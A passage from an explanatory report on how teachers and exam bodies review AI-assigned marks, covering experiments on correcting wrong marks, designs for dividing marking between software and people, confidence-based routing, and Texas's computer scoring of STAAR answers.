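The Greek experiment is the most direct test of whether teachers correct wrong marks. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher one piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher was randomly given work that deserved either 8 or 2, so the mark was three points too harsh or too generous. Also at random, half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half that an AI grading system had.

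A checklist told the teachers which of the student's five answers were correct. The right mark was 8 if four answers were correct and 2 if only one was. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the right one. A teacher who did not change the 5 would be three points out in either case.

| Right mark | Who supposedly gave the 5 | Average distance of teachers' marks from the right mark |
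|---|---|---|
| 8 | A colleague | 1.38 |
| 8 | An AI | 1.58 |
| 2 | A colleague | 1.93 |
| 2 | An AI | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when these were labelled as coming from AI. Before any adjustment, the remaining error was 0.20 larger on average, or about 14%. The widely quoted figure of 22% comes from an estimate of 0.30, which adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The plausible range for that estimate is 0.10 to 0.50, so the AI label probably made a difference, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

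On a ten-point scale, 0.30 of a point is equivalent to three marks out of 100. Three more marks on the League of Nations essay would have raised the student's overall mark from 58.8 to 60, enough to enter the advanced class.

When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is uncertain. The plausible range runs from 0.63 in one direction to 0.41 in the other, which includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, the effect of the label differed significantly between harsh and generous marks.

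The label matters less than the error that remained under either one. The checklist told teachers which answers were right, so the right mark was easy to work out, yet teachers reviewing a colleague's harsh mark still finished an average of 1.38 points away from the right mark. Half of them might have fixed the mark completely while the others left it alone, or nearly everyone might have moved it partway. A history teacher reviewing a mark for an argument has no such checklist, although she also has more reason to care than someone filling in a seven-minute survey.

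The experiment compared two labels, and no group of teachers marked the work without seeing a suggested 5. It therefore can't show whether teachers who review AI marks do better or worse than teachers who mark alone, or how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. Some teachers might have given the weak answer more than 2 anyway, out of kindness or to credit effort. All the suggested marks were wrong, so the experiment also can't show how teachers treat correct ones.

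The direction of the effect still matters, because Sunkavalli found that many LLMs mark harshly. If the Greek result holds elsewhere, teachers will be slowest to correct the overly harsh marks that these models tend to give.

### Why teachers left harsh AI marks alone

Goulas and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived competence. After marking, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and whether the teachers could follow the reasoning. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third factor, and attributed about 73% of the harsh-mark effect to perceived ability and about 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares total more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou told Monash Business School.

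The paper's own ratings don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the mark was harsh or generous. If strictness had made the AI look competent, they should have rated it higher when it marked harshly, but their opinion of it didn't change. They did think less of a harsh colleague than a generous one. Perhaps teachers corrected a harsh mark more when it came from a colleague because it looked unreasonable, while they took the AI's mark as the result of applying rules.

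The ratings can't settle the question, because teachers gave them after marking. A teacher who left the 5 in place might have rated the AI as capable in order to justify her decision. Goulas and colleagues call their explanation suggestive and propose testing it by varying what teachers know about a grader's past accuracy.

Teachers said they distrusted AI but still accepted its harsh marks. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the contrast between what teachers said and did surprised her most.

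The effect was largest among humanities teachers (0.53 of a point) and among those who were confident with technology, under 51 or held a postgraduate degree (0.44 to 0.49). It was close to zero among older teachers, science teachers, those with only a first degree and those less confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as a warning about the people who lead AI adoption in schools. The paper is more cautious because the ranges for some groups overlap, by age for example, so the differences between them may be partly chance. The effect among all Greek teachers could also be larger than the average in the experiment, because the participants were older (49 on average) than Greek schoolteachers as a whole (40).

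Research on a different kind of task suggests the same thing. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked AI-generated labels. Those who liked AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Sceptical participants wrongly changed more correct labels but were more accurate overall. Fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes, so the comparison covers only them.

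### Reviewers who mark everything again

The Greek teachers had one short piece of work to check, but the 12 participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) each had 82 answers to check in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They were students and researchers in computer science and psychology, and all had marking experience. OpenAI's o4-mini had already marked the answers, and the experimenters told participants that university rules required a person to check its marks.

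Most of them started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later said this was inefficient and that they couldn't have finished that way. One psychologist complained, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything." Several felt bored, useless or frustrated. One group blamed the layout of the answers, which looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits.

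A thorough review of essays would run into the same problem. If each essay is 1,000 words long and the history teacher reads 250 words a minute, she needs four minutes per essay and two hours for all 30. She needs at least that long to notice mistakes of judgement. Marking and commenting from scratch takes her seven and a half hours, so reviewing the AI's marks could save her at most five and a half. If a tool saves her more than that, she is not reading every essay in full.

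The groups then considered which answers were worth checking. They suggested answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers and narrow fails, and some chose the answers that were quickest or most fun to check. Each choice protects different students. Reviewers who check only narrow fails will catch essays that the AI marked too harshly but miss those that passed by mistake.

Some participants were also reluctant to lower marks. One looked for marks the AI had wrongly given and felt bad about taking them away. Another decided to look only for students the AI had wrongly failed, because "too many points do not hurt the student", and enjoyed the task more. A similar reluctance could help explain why the Greek teachers' final marks were further from the right mark when it was 2 than when it was 8. But when students compete for places, a generous mark for one can take a place from another.

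Participants also disagreed about who was responsible for a mistake. One group felt that a person had to answer for every grade, which pushed its members to check everything. A participant in another group felt safer because she was sharing the decision with the AI. If a school doesn't say who is responsible, some reviewers will redo all the work and others will check less carefully.

When the four groups designed their own interfaces, two deliberately left out an approve-or-reject button for each answer because it would encourage them to mark every answer again. Some tools do the opposite and make teachers confirm each student's feedback before release. A button for each essay also encourages teachers to click through without reading, but a single button at the end doesn't show them which essays need attention.

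The workshops collected ideas and descriptions and didn't measure how many mistakes the participants found. All 12 participants were between 20 and 32, none had used AI for marking before, and the computer science groups checked answers that an AI had both written and marked. Their accounts still show that people can't follow the instruction "review the AI's marks" until someone tells them how many answers to read and what to look for.

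### People who overrule correct advice

A reviewer can also make the software's marks worse. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They defined good praise as recognising something specific the student did and the effort behind it, so a bare "good job" doesn't count.

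Each person judged 20 replies without AI and 20 with each of four kinds of AI help: a verdict alone, a verdict with written reasons, a verdict with the relevant words highlighted, and a verdict with both. The verdict was deliberately wrong on 4 of every 20 replies, so the AI alone would score 80%. In the table, "wrong when AI wrong" is the share of those 4 replies that people also got wrong, and "wrong when AI right" is the share of the other 16 that they got wrong.

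| Help from the AI | Tutors: correct | Tutors: wrong when AI wrong | Tutors: wrong when AI right | Public: correct | Public: wrong when AI wrong | Public: wrong when AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 52% | 25% | 71% | 54% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 70% | 66% | 21% | 74% | 76% | 13% |
| Verdict and reasons | 73% | 75% | 16% | 75% | 80% | 12% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 71% | 65% | 20% | 76% | 79% | 10% |
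| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 73% | 72% | 16% | 77% | 84% | 8% |

People with AI help did slightly better than people without it, but no group matched the AI's own score of 80%, which those with help would have reached by accepting all its judgments. The tutors gained less from the help than the public did, because they more often overruled the AI when it was right.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a difference between experts and novices, but the tutors were 22 on average and, without AI, scored no better than the public. The result shows that people who think of themselves as trained for a task may overrule correct advice even when they are no better at it than anyone else. It doesn't show that a teacher with 20 years' experience would gain little from AI advice.

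Reviewers missed the AI's mistakes partly because they deferred to it, but mostly because they couldn't judge those replies well themselves. Even without AI help, people misjudged about half of the four replies the AI got wrong, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Seeing the AI's verdict raised that share to 66% for tutors and 76% for the public. Teachers are likely to have the same trouble catching AI mistakes on partial or ambiguous answers, which human raters and software both struggle to mark.

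*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mistake among professional radiologists. AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, because they gave those predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, although the two overlap. Similarly, a teacher who is impressed by a fluent essay may treat a high mark from the software as a second opinion, when the same fluency may have influenced both judgments.

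Review seems to help in some cases. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), novice markers became significantly more accurate when they saw an LLM's scores and explanations. On a set of essays that even people found hard to mark, human markers who used the model's output did better than the model alone, which had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.55. This suggests that people add most where the software is weak. Checking marks the software already gets right mostly gives teachers chances to introduce errors.

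### Explanations persuade people either way

Many people propose having the AI give reasons for each mark, so that the teacher can judge whether the reasons are sound. In Chen and colleagues' study, written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Tutors who saw the AI's reasons made fewer mistakes than tutors who saw only its verdict when the AI was right (16% versus 21%), but more when it was wrong (75% versus 66%). The overall gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

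Whether reasons help therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If w is the share of its verdicts that are wrong, then:

share people get wrong = w × (wrong when AI wrong) + (1 − w) × (wrong when AI right)

When the AI was wrong 20% of the time (w = 0.2), its reasons cut the tutors' errors from about 30% to 27%. Before rounding, the reasons raised tutors' error rate by 9 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when it was right. These effects cancel out when 9w = 5(1 − w), or w = 0.36. If tutors reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, its reasons would make them less accurate once it was wrong more than about a third of the time. The threshold was slightly lower for the public. People might trust a worse AI less after seeing it fail, which would change these thresholds. Chen and colleagues may also have encouraged trust by making sure the AI was right on the first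 five replies.

Some marking software gives a different mark from the human marker more often than that, as GPT-5 did on 42% of schoolchildren's science answers. When a mark is one point too low, its explanation can sound as reasonable as an explanation of the right mark, because both describe real features of the answer. Teachers are most likely to catch a false explanation, such as one that credits a step the student never wrote, by checking it against the student's work.

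Explanations also take time to read. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on each reply when they saw only the AI's verdict, about 10 seconds when they also saw its reasons, and 7 seconds when they had no AI. Highlighting took as long as written reasons but had no clear effect on how much tutors relied on the AI. Chen and colleagues wonder whether busy teachers working late at night would skip the explanation and accept the mark, but their study couldn't test this.

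### How a school could check its reviewers

Two registered trials should fill some of the gaps, though neither registry entry lists results. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned for about 1,500 teachers to mark short examples with no AI, with an AI's mark, or with the mark and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI's marks would be right and some wrong. The trial would add a comparison group that marks without AI and show whether teachers can tell good advice from bad.

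The other trial is *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, with 3,000 teachers planned. Each teacher marks one real handwritten script. A third have no AI, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an assistant set to be either fair or harsh. The researchers also vary the student's name to test whether AI help reduces or increases any bias the name causes. Megalokonomou is separately developing training that shows teachers when their judgement is likely to go wrong, but its effects are still unknown.

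A school that uses AI marking might look at how often its teachers change the marks, but that figure is hard to interpret. If teachers change 2% of them, the software may be very accurate, or the teachers may be approving marks without reading the work. The same problem arose with mark schemes in the Washington pilot, where none of the teachers Tian and colleagues surveyed reported making major changes to the AI's drafts. The drafts may have been good, or the teachers may have anchored on them.

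A better test is for an exam body to plant mistakes. It could take scripts that a careful panel has already marked, attach marks it knows to be wrong, mix them in with the real AI marks, and count how many the reviewers correct. The wrong marks should include some that are too high and some that are too low. The exam body should also plant some correct marks, to see whether reviewers wrongly change them. The test needs many planted mistakes, because if reviewers corrected 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The exam body would also have to replace the planted marks before any student received one.

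A colleague could test the history teacher by changing the software's marks on a few old essays from another class and seeing which changed marks she questions. If she misses most of them, she could start writing down her own mark for each essay before looking at the software's.

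## How can marking be divided between software and people?

Ways of dividing marking between people and software differ a lot in how much human reading they need and how many wrong marks they leave. Having people mark only the answers the software is likely to get wrong needs the least human reading, but it depends on a reliable way of finding those answers. Having a person and the software mark everything separately leaves the fewest mistakes but takes more human time than ordinary marking. Having a teacher review every mark the software proposes may save some time; in one timed comparison the saving was about 23%, not counting preparation.

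### Five ways to share the work

Williamson's paper for Ofqual compares five designs. The advisory guidelines on technology-based assessment from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers (ITC/ATP) also list five, including software alone and people alone. They do not include a person reviewing every mark, which Williamson adds and calls "admittedly expensive". The table applies her five designs to the history teacher's 30 essays.

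| Design | What the teacher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks, a person checks a sample | Reads 6 essays | The other 24 marks stand, right or wrong |
| Software marks, a person reviews everything | Reads 30 essays | Slow, and the suggested mark influences hers |
| Parallel marking | Marks 30 essays, and a colleague reads those where the two marks differ a lot | Takes more time than ordinary marking |
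| Routing | Marks the essays that a rule selects | The rule may miss mistakes, and students face different markers |
| Splitting the criteria | Marks argument and evidence in all 30 essays and leaves expression to the software | She still reads everything, and the criteria overlap |

Checking a sample takes little time until the teacher finds a mistake. Suppose one of the six essays she checks is marked 15 too low. If she can see why, perhaps because the software ignored everything after a long quotation, she can re-mark only the essays with long quotations. If she can't, one wrong mark in six suggests that about four of the other 24 are wrong too, and she doesn't know which. Williamson asks whether an exam body in this position would have to re-mark every script by hand.

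Dividing essays between software and a teacher can be unfair even when both mark competently. If the software marks 10 points lower than the teacher on average, students whose essays go to the teacher gain about 10 points just because the routing rule picked them. The school would first have to bring the two averages into line, and also check whether the rule sends some groups of students to the teacher more often than others.

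In parallel marking, the school has to decide what to do with two marks. Williamson, Xi and Breyer's 2012 framework describes three possibilities. If the teacher gives an essay 64 and the software gives it 52, the school could keep the 64 and use the 52 only as a check, sending the essay to a colleague because the gap is more than, say, 10 marks. It could average the two marks, which gives 58. Or it could add the teacher's mark to the software's formula as one more feature, with its own weight.

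Software that marks too harshly distorts both the check and the average. If its marks are typically 12 below the teacher's, averaging the two lowers students' results by about 6 marks, and the 10-mark rule means a colleague has to look at most of the class's work. Here too, the school needs to correct the software's average before it compares individual marks.

### Giving the software one criterion

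The history teacher's scheme gives 40 marks for argument, 40 for evidence and 20 for expression, so it seems natural to leave expression to the software. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoGrader*, cite research finding that LLMs judge structure, coherence and basic language well but struggle with originality. They interviewed six university instructors about marking project reports. All six were open to AI help, and most wanted to keep control of key parts of the process.

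The system the researchers then built doesn't divide the criteria cleanly between the LLM and the instructor. The LLM suggests criteria, and the instructor selects and refines them. The LLM scores every report on each criterion, the instructor chooses a few reports as benchmarks, and the LLM compares the rest with those. The instructor can change any comment, but the LLM proposes scores even for the criteria that most need her judgement, so she sees a suggestion before making up her mind.

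The history teacher could avoid that by hiding the software's marks until she has set her own. She would save little time, because she would still have to read every essay to judge the argument. If deciding the expression mark takes her one minute per essay, she would save half an hour over the class.

Williamson warns that such a split can credit a student twice for the same quality. The software might give a fluent essay 18 out of 20 for expression, and the teacher, impressed by the same fluency, might raise the argument mark from 30 to 32. The split also leaves grammar to the software, and the LLMs in Kucia and colleagues' study marked grammar especially harshly.

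### Checking 1,000 answers

The other four designs are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose an exam body has 1,000 short answers to one question, each deserving one mark or none, and the software marks 80 incorrectly. The table shows how each design performs under simple assumptions about the people involved.

| Design | Assumption | Answers people read | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | None | 0 | 80 |
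| Random sample of a quarter | People correct every mistake they see | 250 | 60 |
| Review of every mark | People correct 60% of the mistakes and leave correct marks alone | 1,000 | 32 |
| Routing a quarter | The selected answers contain 60% of the mistakes, and people correct all of those | 250 | 32 |
| Parallel marking | The person also gets 8% wrong, independently of the software, and a third reader settles every difference correctly | About 1,150 | About 6 |

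A random quarter of the answers contains about a quarter of the mistakes, so people who review it correct 20 of the 80. The routed quarter contains 48 mistakes, so routing leaves as few wrong marks as a full review while people read only a quarter of the answers.

In parallel marking, the person also mismarks 8% of the 80 answers that the software got wrong, or about 6. Because there are only two possible marks, the person and the software agree on the wrong one, and nobody looks again. They disagree on about 147 answers, with the software wrong on half of them and the person wrong on the other half. A third reader settles these, which brings the total to roughly 1,150 readings by people.

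Whether parallel marking adds too much work depends on what it replaces. People already mark nearly every written answer in England's public exams. Under these assumptions, a single human marker would leave 80 wrong marks. Adding the software would remove about 74 of them and require 147 extra readings, or about two for each mistake removed. A teacher who used parallel marking to reduce her workload would have more marking to do.

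A professor at Hult, a business school, uses this design on a small scale. His course assistant marks the short answers as usual, and an AI model also marks them as a "blunder stopper". The model, Llama 3.3, runs on a rented processor and takes about five minutes to mark one student's ten answers, or about five hours for a class of 60. The computing costs little, but the assistant does as much marking as before.

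### Assumptions that change the ranking

The table is too favourable to some designs, because its figures are based on people making no mistakes when they check a sample or mark routed answers, but being wrong 8% of the time in parallel marking. The next table first includes human mistakes in every design, then changes one further assumption.

| Design | Simple case | People make mistakes too | Further change |
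|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of a quarter | 60 | 80 | No change |
| Review of every mark | 32 | 60 | 246 if reviewers behave like the tutors in *AI Knows Best?* |
| Routing a quarter | 32 | 52 | 80 if the rule picks answers no better than chance |
| Parallel marking | 6 | 18 | 40 if the person and the software share 32 mistakes |

If people marking afresh get 8% wrong, those who re-mark a random quarter correct the software's 20 mistakes and make about 20 of their own. The exam body pays for 250 readings and ends up with about as many mistakes as before. In routing, people also make about 20 mistakes, but they correct 48 of the software's. The table's figure for full review includes about 28 added mistakes, on the assumption that reviewers also spoil 3% of the 920 correct marks. In parallel marking, the third reader gets about 12 of the 147 disputed answers wrong.

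Full review, in which a person checks every mark the software gives, is the most sensitive to how people behave. In *AI Knows Best?*, trained tutors who saw only an AI's verdict were wrong on 66% of the replies it got wrong and 21% of those it got right. If software marked 1,000 answers with 92% accuracy, reviewers with those error rates would leave about 53 of its 80 errors in place and change about 193 correct marks to wrong ones. The total of 246 wrong marks would be three times as many as the software made alone. The tutors' task was hard and their AI was less accurate than this, so examiners would probably do much better. But when software is already right 92% of the time, careless changes to correct marks can easily outnumber the corrections.

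Routing answers to people works only if the rule finds the software's mistakes and people mark the routed answers more accurately than the software does. The software gets 48 of the 250 routed answers wrong (19%), so people help only if they get fewer than 48 wrong. They may not, because partial and ambiguous answers are hard for people too.

Parallel marking depends on the person and the software making mistakes independently. If they make the same mistake on 32 answers, instead of the 6 expected by chance, nobody reviews those 32 because the two marks agree. An unclear mark scheme could easily lead both to make the same mistakes.

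Random sampling does poorly in both tables, but they leave out its main benefit, which is information about the marks as a whole. If 20 of 250 sampled marks are wrong, the exam body can estimate that between about 5% and 11% of all the marks are wrong. It may also find a cause. If 15 of the 20 mistakes came from an acceptable synonym missing from the mark scheme, the exam body could add the synonym, re-mark every answer that used it and correct about 45 of the other 60 mistakes without reading them one by one. This works best for mistakes that follow a pattern, which software is more likely to make than a team of examiners.

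### Finding the answers that need a person

Most routing rules rely on the software's confidence in its own mark. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes several ways earlier systems measured this confidence. Some used the probability that the model gave to its chosen mark, and another used the similarity on which the software had based its mark.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer, 2026) starts from the distinction between marking accurately and estimating confidence well. If software marks 92% of answers correctly but gives them all the same confidence score, the scores don't help the exam body find the other 8%. LLMs can also be confidently wrong, and Williamson warns that an AI system's confidence doesn't necessarily reflect its accuracy.

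Developers try to fix this by calibrating the model, so that it is right about 90% of the time on answers where it reports 90% confidence. Suppose a model's raw scores for "correct" and "incorrect" are 2 and 0. The usual formula turns them into a confidence of e² ÷ (e² + e⁰), or 88%. If the model turns out to be right only 73% of the time on answers like this, the developers can divide all its raw scores by 2, which lowers the confidence to e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰), or 73%. This method, called temperature scaling, doesn't change the mark, because "correct" still has the higher score.

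*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on short answers from three datasets. The system marked the answers it was confident about and passed the others to people, then learned from their corrections. It could mark 35% to 65% of the answers with a quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, of at least 0.80. Agreement was 0.347 lower on the answers it would have passed on, so the confidence scores separated easier answers from harder ones.

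People would still have to mark between 350 and 650 of every 1,000 answers, well above the 250 in the example. Kortemeyer's calculus experiment left people an even larger share, about 70%. Software can also reach a kappa of 0.80 despite a steady bias, such as giving every essay one mark too few on a six-point scale.

Someone then has to decide how much confidence is enough. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* describes a system whose developers chose the cutoff with Youden's index. Applied to routing, the index would be:

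Youden's index = share of wrong marks sent to people + share of right marks left to the software − 1

In the 1,000-answer example, the rule sends 60% of the wrong marks to people and leaves 718 of the 920 right marks (78%) to the software, so the index is 0.60 + 0.78 − 1 = 0.38. A rule that picked answers at random would score 0. The index gives equal weight to missing 1% of the wrong marks and needlessly rereading 1% of the right ones. In a certificate exam, a wrong mark harms a student far more than an extra reading burdens the exam body, so it would make more sense to require higher confidence before accepting the software's mark, and so send more answers to people.

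### A mathematics course that tried to flag mistakes

Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, tried to identify unreliable marks by having a language model mark each answer several times. In two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, students sat six supervised 10-minute tests, each with two handwritten exercises. Together, the tests could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20.

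The marking had five steps:

1. The instructors wrote a full solution and a detailed mark scheme for each exercise.
2. They scanned the answer sheets, and software cut out each answer box and removed everything that identified the student.
3. GPT-5.1 marked each answer five times, using the question, the solution, the mark scheme and the image of the answer.
4. A program took the highest of the five marks as the provisional one and flagged answers on which the five differed a lot.
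5. An instructor looked at the answer, the five marks and the model's reasoning, then accepted or changed the provisional mark.

The researchers chose the highest mark to protect students from marks that were too low, but this can make the provisional mark too high. An answer with marks of 6, 6, 6, 7 and 10, for example, gets a provisional 10. They found no cutoff that reliably separated harmless variation between the five marks from real mistakes, so they had a person check every answer. Cutoffs probably failed because a model that misunderstands the mark scheme in the same way five times will give five similar wrong marks.

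The mark scheme took the most work. An early version for a question about a limit gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly", and GPT-5.1 gave credit for any factorisation, even if it didn't help solve the problem. It also tended to give full credit when it found something resembling the right answer. The researchers rewrote their schemes as lists of small steps, usually worth 2 or 3 points each, and stated which alternative methods to accept.

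They then timed six experienced graders on six of the questions. For each question, two graders marked 30 answers with and without the software's help. One started with the software and the other without it, so that growing familiarity with the question wouldn't favour either method. Each grader warmed up on 15 other answers before the timing began.

Marking with the software took 23.3% less time on average, but the plausible range was wide, from 1.1% to 40.5%. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 16%, but the 12 published comparisons work out at 23%. In two of those comparisons, the graders took 17% and 32% longer with the software. Both had used it first, which suggests that it takes some getting used to.

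Quality is harder to judge. When two graders marked without the software, their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 in quadratic weighted kappa, depending on the question. Graders who had seen the model's marks agreed with it at 0.50 to 0.91. The second range is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because seeing a mark first pulls people towards it. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues noticed signs of this pull in their data. With the software, the typical gap between marks shrank, but the average gap stayed about the same because about 3% of the model's marks were far from the graders'.

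Agreement was lowest, at 0.50, on a question where both graders expected a step that the mark scheme didn't mention. The researchers conclude that the review limited the effect of the model's occasional errors. But they compared graders with each other and with the model, not with marks agreed by a panel, so the study can't show how many wrong marks got through.

### GPT-4 marks 88% of the answers

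Heinrich, Baily and colleagues gave software a much larger role in the trials they describe in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*. In four undergraduate classes in 2023–24, 271 students wrote 3,080 short answers to 48 questions. Instructors marked about ten randomly chosen answers per question, and GPT-4 marked the remaining 88%.

For each question, GPT-4 received the instructor's criteria, the ten marked answers with their comments, and one new answer to mark. Students received GPT-4's mark and comments and could ask for a person to mark the answer again.

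No answer was marked by both a human and GPT-4, so the researchers couldn't calculate agreement. Instead, they used the random split to compare how closely each set of marks followed students' results on the rest of the test. If GPT-4 marked carelessly, its marks should follow those results less closely than the instructors' marks did. Over all four classes, the two sets of marks followed them about equally closely. GPT-4's marks followed them significantly less closely in two classes and significantly more closely in one.

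Students asked for a new mark on 1.41% of answers, or about 43, and the rate was slightly higher for answers marked by a person. Only one request revealed an important mistake, which happened when somebody copied GPT-4's output into the wrong place. Other mistakes may have gone unreported, because, as Heinrich and colleagues point out, nobody complained about getting too many points. A new mark could also be lower, which gave students with a small grievance a reason not to ask, and students at this university rarely contest grades.

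Requests like these can't correct many mistakes. At that rate, 1,000 students' answers would lead to about 14 requests. If the software had marked 80 of those answers wrongly, at least 66 wrong marks would remain even if every request were justified.

Heinrich and colleagues conclude that the approach greatly increases what instructors can do, because instructors gave detailed comments to classes averaging almost 70 students. They think instructors would normally do this only for classes a third or a quarter of that size. But the researchers didn't time anyone, so the time saving is an inference. The instructors marked only 12% of the answers, which must have saved a lot of marking, but they also had to write criteria and model comments for each of 48 questions and transfer GPT-4's output to the course website.

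### When the preparation pays off

The Brussels timings also exclude preparation. The graders started with scanned answers and finished mark schemes, while the instructors had spent time writing and testing those schemes and checking student numbers by hand. A school can work out how many answers it needs before the software saves any time at all:

answers needed = preparation time ÷ (marking time per answer × share of time saved)

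Suppose preparing a question for the software takes two extra hours and marking an answer by hand takes one minute. If the software saves 23.3% of marking time, the school breaks even at 120 ÷ 0.233, or about 515 answers. The break-even point is about 300 answers at the top of the plausible range of savings and nearly 11,000 at the bottom. Large university courses and exam bodies can reach 515 answers, and reusing a question spreads the preparation time over more answers.

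The history teacher spends seven and a half hours marking and commenting on 30 essays. Cutting that by 23.3% would save her an hour and three-quarters, so she would lose time overall if scanning the essays, rewriting her mark scheme and testing it took longer than that. Nobody has shown that the 23.3% figure applies to essays. The economics assistants in Lu and colleagues' trial, who reviewed AI comments on essays, saved no time.

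The evidence is stronger for lesson preparation than for marking. Libnanews describes a randomised trial of Aila, a British planning assistant, whose main analysis included 416 primary teachers. Teachers with access to Aila spent 24% less time on the preparation tasks studied than those without it. Both groups could use other AI tools, so the figure measures what Aila added. The trial did not measure marking, where a teacher has to judge someone else's writing.

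### Computer scoring in Texas

Texas combines several of these designs in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). More than 3.2 million students took its reading tests in spring 2026, according to KSAT, a San Antonio broadcaster. The Texas Education Agency began scoring written answers by computer in December 2023, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. The software learned from thousands of answers that people had already scored. The agency says that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results.

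It also has people rescore the longer written answers of students who finished one point below the next performance level. This chooses answers for review by consequences instead of confidence, so people check the scores where a small mistake matters most. But it helps only students just below a boundary, because a student who crossed the boundary on a generous score keeps that score.

For other students, the school has to request a rescore. Requests to rescore reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in 2026, when the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58% of the scores that were raised, and people had given 42%. KSAT reports that more than 250 school districts and charter networks submitted the requests, while Blaze Media attributed them to families.

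The error rates of computers and people can't be worked out from the 58% to 42% split without knowing how many answers each scored. If computers had scored three-quarters of the answers and people a quarter, people's scores would have been corrected about twice as often as computers' scores. Even that would not be a fair comparison, because people may have scored the harder answers.

The rescored answers were also far from a random sample, because a district pays $50 for each submitted test whose score doesn't change and so has good reason to send only those likely to gain points. One district official said the district had submitted tests two points below a boundary because the state already rescored those one point below. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34% came back with higher scores. If it paid for all the others, the cost was about $168,000, but it estimates that the rescoring,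 including the state's automatic reviews, helped five schools improve their official ratings. North East, a district in San Antonio, looked at several students' scores and decided that requests wouldn't be worthwhile.

The growth in requests doesn't show that scoring got worse. A director of a Texas school accountability centre told KSAT that more districts had learned about the process. Requests tripled in 2026 while corrections roughly doubled, as one would expect if districts had started to submit weaker cases.

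All the changes that Blaze Media reported were also upward, so the figures include no answers that the computer or a person had scored too generously. Some of the increases may reflect ordinary disagreement between scorers rather than mistakes in the first score. If two trained scorers disagreed on 40% of these answers, and the second score was higher in half of those cases, about 20% of rescored answers would go up even if the first scores were no worse than the second. That is close to the share that went up in Texas, about 21%.

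Rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests, but that isn't an error rate, because schools asked for rescores on only about 2% of the tests. To measure one, the state could draw 1,000 answers at random, have the computer and a trained scorer each mark them, and compare both sets of scores with those of a panel that had seen neither. If either marker was wrong on about 8% of the answers, a sample of that size would estimate its error rate to within two percentage points.

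## Does a student need a human to explain a mark?

A student needs somebody who can compare her work with the mark scheme, explain why the mark fits, and change it if it doesn't. That person doesn't have to be the original marker, so a student's claim to an explanation doesn't by itself rule out automated marking. But poor marking is still unacceptable when students can appeal, because most students with a wrong mark never will.

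### Four things a student can ask for

People often ask for AI marking to be "transparent" without saying what students should be able to find out. The UK government's definitions, which Williamson follows, distinguish transparency (telling people when, how and why an organisation uses AI) from explainability (how far people can understand the way the system reaches its decisions). A student who got 60 for her League of Nations essay could want four different things.

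| What the student wants | Her question | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know AI was used | Did a person mark this? | Label every mark it produces | Decide to tell her, and say what the AI did |
| To know the criteria | What earns marks? | Work from a published mark scheme | Write the scheme and check that the software follows it |
| To get the reason for this mark | Why 60 and not 64? | Show a calculation or write a rationale, depending on the system | Check the reason against the essay |
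| To contest the mark | Will somebody look again? | Mark the essay again | Decide whether the mark should change |

Using software may make the marking criteria clearer. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026) describes a tool he made for his engineering classes. An administrator at his school liked it mainly because it requires a mark scheme. Teachers write mark schemes for big projects but rarely for daily work, which often comes back marked only "credit" or "no credit".

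Even when the criteria are published, the software may not follow them. In the Washington pilot, it took off points for things the engineering teacher's mark scheme didn't mention. Ofqual also requires exam bodies to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer. Williamson points out that an exam body would struggle to show it had done this if it couldn't see how its software reached a mark.

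### A true explanation and a good one

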